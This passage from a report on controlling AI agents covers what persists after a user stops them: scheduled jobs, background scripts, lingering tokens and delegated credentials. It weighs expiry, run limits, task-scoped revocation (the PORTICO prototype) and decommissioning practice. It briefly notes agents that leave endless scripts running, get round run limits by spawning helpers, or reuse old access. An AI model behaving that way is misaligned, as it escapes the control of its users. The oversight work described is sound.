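| 1 day | 12 | 24 | 89 | 99% |
| 7 days | 84 | 168 | 12 | 46% |
| 30 days | 360 | 720 | 2 | 10% |
| 90 days | 1,080 | 2,160 | 0 | 0% |

The best renewal interval depends on how much it costs to let a forgotten job run and to let a wanted one lapse. For example, users might forget 20 of 100 such jobs and still want the other 80. If a forgotten job costs $1 a day and a wanted job that lapses costs $20, monthly renewal is cheapest at about $460, compared with about $800 for weekly renewal and $900 for a 90-day interval. But if a forgotten job does $10 of damage a day, weekly renewal costs about $1,400 and monthly renewal about $3,200. A job that only reads could therefore have a long interval, while one that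 deletes mail or spends money should have a short one.

A reminder makes short intervals much less risky. If the weekly job lapses only when the user misses both the first request and the reminder, the chance of a lapse falls from 46% to about 3%. The real improvement would be smaller, because somebody on a two-week holiday may miss both.

The main objection to expiry is that it breaks useful long jobs. A job that watches for a product recall may have nothing to report for a year, and its owner may have set it up to avoid having to think about recalls. If the job expires unnoticed, the owner will wrongly believe it is still running and could miss an important recall. Claude Code's cloud and desktop jobs avoid this problem because they don't expire after seven days, but people can also forget about them for the longest time.

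A product could reduce the harm from a lapsed job by pausing it instead of deleting it, keeping its instructions, and telling the user it has stopped. The user can also choose an end date at the start. OpenAI's illustration of a scheduled task, a reminder for a mother's birthday, has its end date set to "Never". That suits a birthday reminder but not a task that tracks a package due within a week.

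### Limits on runs, money and silence

Within the same time limit, a fast job can do far more than a slow one. The OpenID Foundation (2025), which develops standards for signing in to online services, therefore suggests credentials that work for only a fixed number of operations. Even if nobody revokes such a credential in time, the agent can't perform more than that number of operations with it.

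A limit of 168 runs would end an hourly job after a week and a job that runs every five minutes after 14 hours. A daily job would last more than five months, so a product might also set a time limit and stop the job at whichever limit comes first. The agent's helpers would have to share the same allowance, or the agent could get around the limit by starting more of them. A limit on model calls wouldn't stop background scripts that don't use a model, like the two endless scripts in Shapira and colleagues' study.

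A spending limit protects the user from paying for a forgotten job only if the provider checks it before each run. The Deep Research user was billed €138 despite having set a cap.

Having an agent pause when the user doesn't respond takes less of the user's attention than regular renewal, because the agent contacts the user only when it needs a decision. One way to do this is Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID standard. As *AI Identity* (2026) describes it, the agent sends its request to the service that manages the user's sign-in, which prompts the user to approve it on a registered device. The agent gets a token only if the user approves. The agent could keep doing other work while it waits, so CIBA by itself pauses a single action rather than the whole agent.

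Requiring approval protects against a sensitive action overnight, but not against hundreds of small actions that don't need approval. Asking the user about every one of them isn't practical. In an example from the OpenID Foundation, an analyst tells an agent to rearrange an advertising budget, which could lead to hundreds of separate changes within seconds.

### Access that ends with the task

Ending an agent's access when its task ends would remove residual authority even if the user never thought about it again. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) contains the most detailed test of this idea. It presents PORTICO, a program that checks a coding agent's actions before they take effect. PORTICO can end access for one part of a task while the agent continues with the rest.

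In the paper's main example, an agent has to carry a timeout setting from one file into a second.

1. At the start, the agent can use only the first file and its tests. A written contract also lists the second file as something the agent may request.
2. The agent requests the second file. PORTICO checks the contract and issues a temporary permission.
3. The agent edits the file, and the tests pass.
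4. PORTICO treats the passing tests as the end of this part of the task and withdraws the permission.
5. If the agent tries to use the old permission again, PORTICO rejects it. The agent needs a new permission, and it cannot get one just by claiming that it needs the file.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same times but never withdrew them. Both versions completed the same tasks. Afterwards, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse old access, while the other version allowed all ten. In a separate test, all six forbidden writes failed under PORTICO and succeeded without revocation.

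These tests show that the mechanism works, but they do not measure how often agents would misuse old access on their own. PORTICO depends on someone writing an accurate contract and on every action passing through PORTICO. If several actions run at once, an action that PORTICO has already approved might still take effect after the permission ends, unless PORTICO checks the permission again immediately beforehand.

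It is harder to tell when a mailbox task is finished, because no test shows when an inbox is tidy. The product could end access after each run or ask the user to confirm that the task is over. If an hourly job loses access after every run, the scheduler needs a longer-lasting permission of its own to obtain new access without the user. The agent would have access for only a few minutes each hour, but an intruder who took over the scheduler could still obtain access.

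In another design, a separate program holds the real credential and gives the agent only a handle, a reference that works through that program. According to *AI Identity*, a thief who copied the agent's data would get nothing usable, and cancelling the handle would revoke the agent's access.

Revoking an agent's access becomes much harder once the agent has passed it on. Some tokens let an agent make a more limited copy for a helper without contacting the issuer. If the user then revokes the first agent's access, there may be no immediate way to tell everyone who might accept the copies. The OpenID Foundation calls this problem "largely unsolved".

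### Retiring an agent in an organisation

Companies have long faced a similar problem when employees leave. Many use System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM), a standard for creating, changing and removing accounts across many services when somebody joins, moves or leaves. An agent can fall outside this process. If it uses the employee's access, closing the employee's account may stop work that colleagues rely on, while an agent with its own account may keep running with nobody responsible for it.

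The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) recommends treating each agent as a distinct identity with its own lifecycle and accountability. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes recording an owner for every agent and giving it one of four states: registered, active, suspended or retired. It lists the end of a task and the cancellation of a workflow among the reasons to revoke access. When an owner leaves, a company could suspend the agent until someone else takes responsibility for it, which would avoid having an ownerless agent or suddenly losing a useful one.

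Revoking an agent's credentials does not remove the agent from a company's systems. The OpenID Foundation warns that a revoked agent may still have its registration and its trusted relationships with other services, which somebody could use to bring it back. It recommends deleting the agent's identity centrally and signaling every connected service to remove it too.

In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, practitioners advise starting with a review of the agent's last 60 days of activity and a map of who depends on it. A 60-day review could miss a job that runs once a quarter, so the company should also check the agent's schedules. Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket advises giving each agent its own API key, so that the company can tell which agent is running up charges and cancel its key without cutting off the others. Will Pocknell of the technology company Insight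 warns about settings that let one cloud service accept another's tokens, because those settings can remain after the agent is gone.

The same practitioners differ on how much to delete. Guy Bourgault of Concentrix, a technology services company, recommends deactivating an agent and archiving its instructions so that it can return if something breaks. Pocknell describes removing almost every trace of an agent. A company can combine these approaches by cancelling all access at once and keeping the instructions and logs. The four-state proposal also separates revocation from deletion, because an investigator may later need a record of what the agent did.

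### What is available and what is only proposed

According to the OpenID Foundation's 2025 white paper, existing standards work well when one agent uses several tools inside a single company, but less well when an agent acts long after the user's request or uses services from different organisations, as many personal agents do.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still working out what to recommend. In the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether the information that identifies an agent should last only for a task, and how companies should revoke an agent's keys. The planned project covers companies first and may add agents for individuals later. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. By mid-November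 2026, the NIST centre in charge, the NCCoE, offered a summary of the comments on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* but was still collecting more.

Several proposals are drafts at the IETF, a standards body. According to a notice in one draft (IETF, 2026), such documents last at most six months unless somebody updates or replaces them, and others should cite them only as "work in progress". *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposal from outside the IETF, recommends a time limit whenever a user passes authority to an agent.

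| Measure | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived access tokens with limited permissions | In use | Google and Microsoft documentation |
| Central control of agents within one company | Possible with existing standards | OpenID Foundation, October 2025 |
| Agent identity products from Microsoft and Okta | In development or being introduced | OpenID Foundation, October 2025 |
| Removing agents through SCIM | Experimental draft | OpenID Foundation, October 2025 |
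| Cancelling all of one user's tokens with a standard request | Draft | Parecki, February 2026 |
| Time limits on delegated authority in OIDC-A | Proposal | *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* |
| Withdrawing access after each part of a task | Research prototype | Santos-Grueiro |
| NIST guidance on agents' identity and access | In preparation | NCCoE, November 2026 |

Shared Signals, an OpenID framework for telling connected services that access has ended, is further along than most of these methods. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) cites documentation for it in Keycloak, a program that companies use to manage sign-ins. But documentation for one program doesn't show that the services an agent uses will receive the signal and act on it.

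### Telling the user what will continue

Even if an agent's work and access end on time, users can hold false beliefs about them until then. In a response to NIST, a community group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) says it focuses on the mismatch between what people and agents expect and what developers have built. A prompt at closing could correct one such mismatch. For the Friday mailbox, it might read: "The hourly check will continue on our server until 18 December. It can read and move your mail. Keep it or stop it?"

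Claude Code already handles the reverse case by warning users who exit that certain work will stop. But a closing prompt can't help a user who shuts the laptop, because the computer may go to sleep before anyone reads it. Browsers also generally limit a closing web page to a standard warning that the company can't reword. A message to the user's phone a few minutes later would cover both situations.

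People may also stop reading such prompts, as the studies of repeated security dialogues mentioned earlier suggest. Zittrain jokes that users will grant any permission to see an animated hamster dance, and the OpenID Foundation predicts that "consent fatigue" will lead people to approve requests by reflex. Neither estimates how soon this happens. Judging from the general finding about repetition, it would probably help to show the prompt only when something will continue, and to skip it if the user has recently confirmed the same job.

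A list of everything active does not interrupt anyone, but the user has to remember to open it. ChatGPT's Scheduled page is close to such a list for one product, although OpenAI tells users to open it on the web if it is missing from the desktop app. In Claude Code, a user can ask, "what scheduled tasks do I have?" Anthropic's documentation says one session can hold up to 50 tasks, and a user with several sessions open would presumably have to ask in each. No company's list can include another company's jobs. A monthly email with the list would reach people who never open the page, and most participants in Balash and colleagues' study wanted similar regular reminders about their connected apps.

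A stop report would show what the product has checked after the user presses Stop. Zhu and Wang's three possible results, described earlier, could apply to each item as well as to the whole task. For the mailbox, a report might look like this:

| Item | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying process | Ended | The server confirms that it has exited |
| Hourly job | Ended | The scheduler no longer has it |
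| Access to the mailbox | Still active | The mail provider still accepts the token |
| One email in progress | Unknown | The mail provider has not replied |

Zhu and Wang's system gave the expected result in all 17 of their test cases. A separate checking program confirmed those 17 records and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately altered. The tests used no outside providers, and the system can never confirm that work has stopped at an outside service that offers no way to check its state. A personal agent connected to many services might often have to report "unknown", and users could learn to ignore that too.

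Zhu and Wang tested only software, so their results don't show whether users would understand such a report. To test closing prompts, researchers could give two groups the same agent, show the prompt to only one group, and ask both the next day what the agent could still do. Repeating this over several weeks would show how soon people stop reading the prompt.

### A routine for ending an agent's work

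The steps below use existing controls. Their order is inferred from how these systems work and suits a task that has ended normally. If the agent is doing damage, it is better to start with step 5, because that can block further changes even when Stop fails.

1. **Stop the task.** Press Stop and wait until the agent is idle. Before closing the window, ask which programs, helpers and jobs it has started. The answer may be incomplete, but it gives the user names to look for.
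2. **Check for background processes.** On the user's own computer, look in the system tray and the list of running processes, where the agent's programs may have unfamiliar names. For a cloud agent, check its status on the company's website.
3. **Delete or pause its jobs.** In ChatGPT, open Scheduled, then check Codex's automations separately. In Claude Code, ask for the list and cancel each unwanted job by name. Delete a job that is no longer needed, since anyone who can open the account can resume a paused one.
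4. **Disconnect accounts in the agent's settings.** In ChatGPT, these are under Settings > Apps. First check whether another job still needs the same account.
5. **Revoke access at the service itself.** Remove the agent from the list of connected apps in the Google, Microsoft or other account. Cancel any API keys made for it, and sign out of websites in the agent's browser.
6. **Check the activity log.** In a mailbox, look at sent, deleted and scheduled messages, and at any new filters or forwarding rules. An email that the agent has already scheduled with the mail provider may still go out after its access has ended. Check again after a day or two, when late charges or actions may have appeared.
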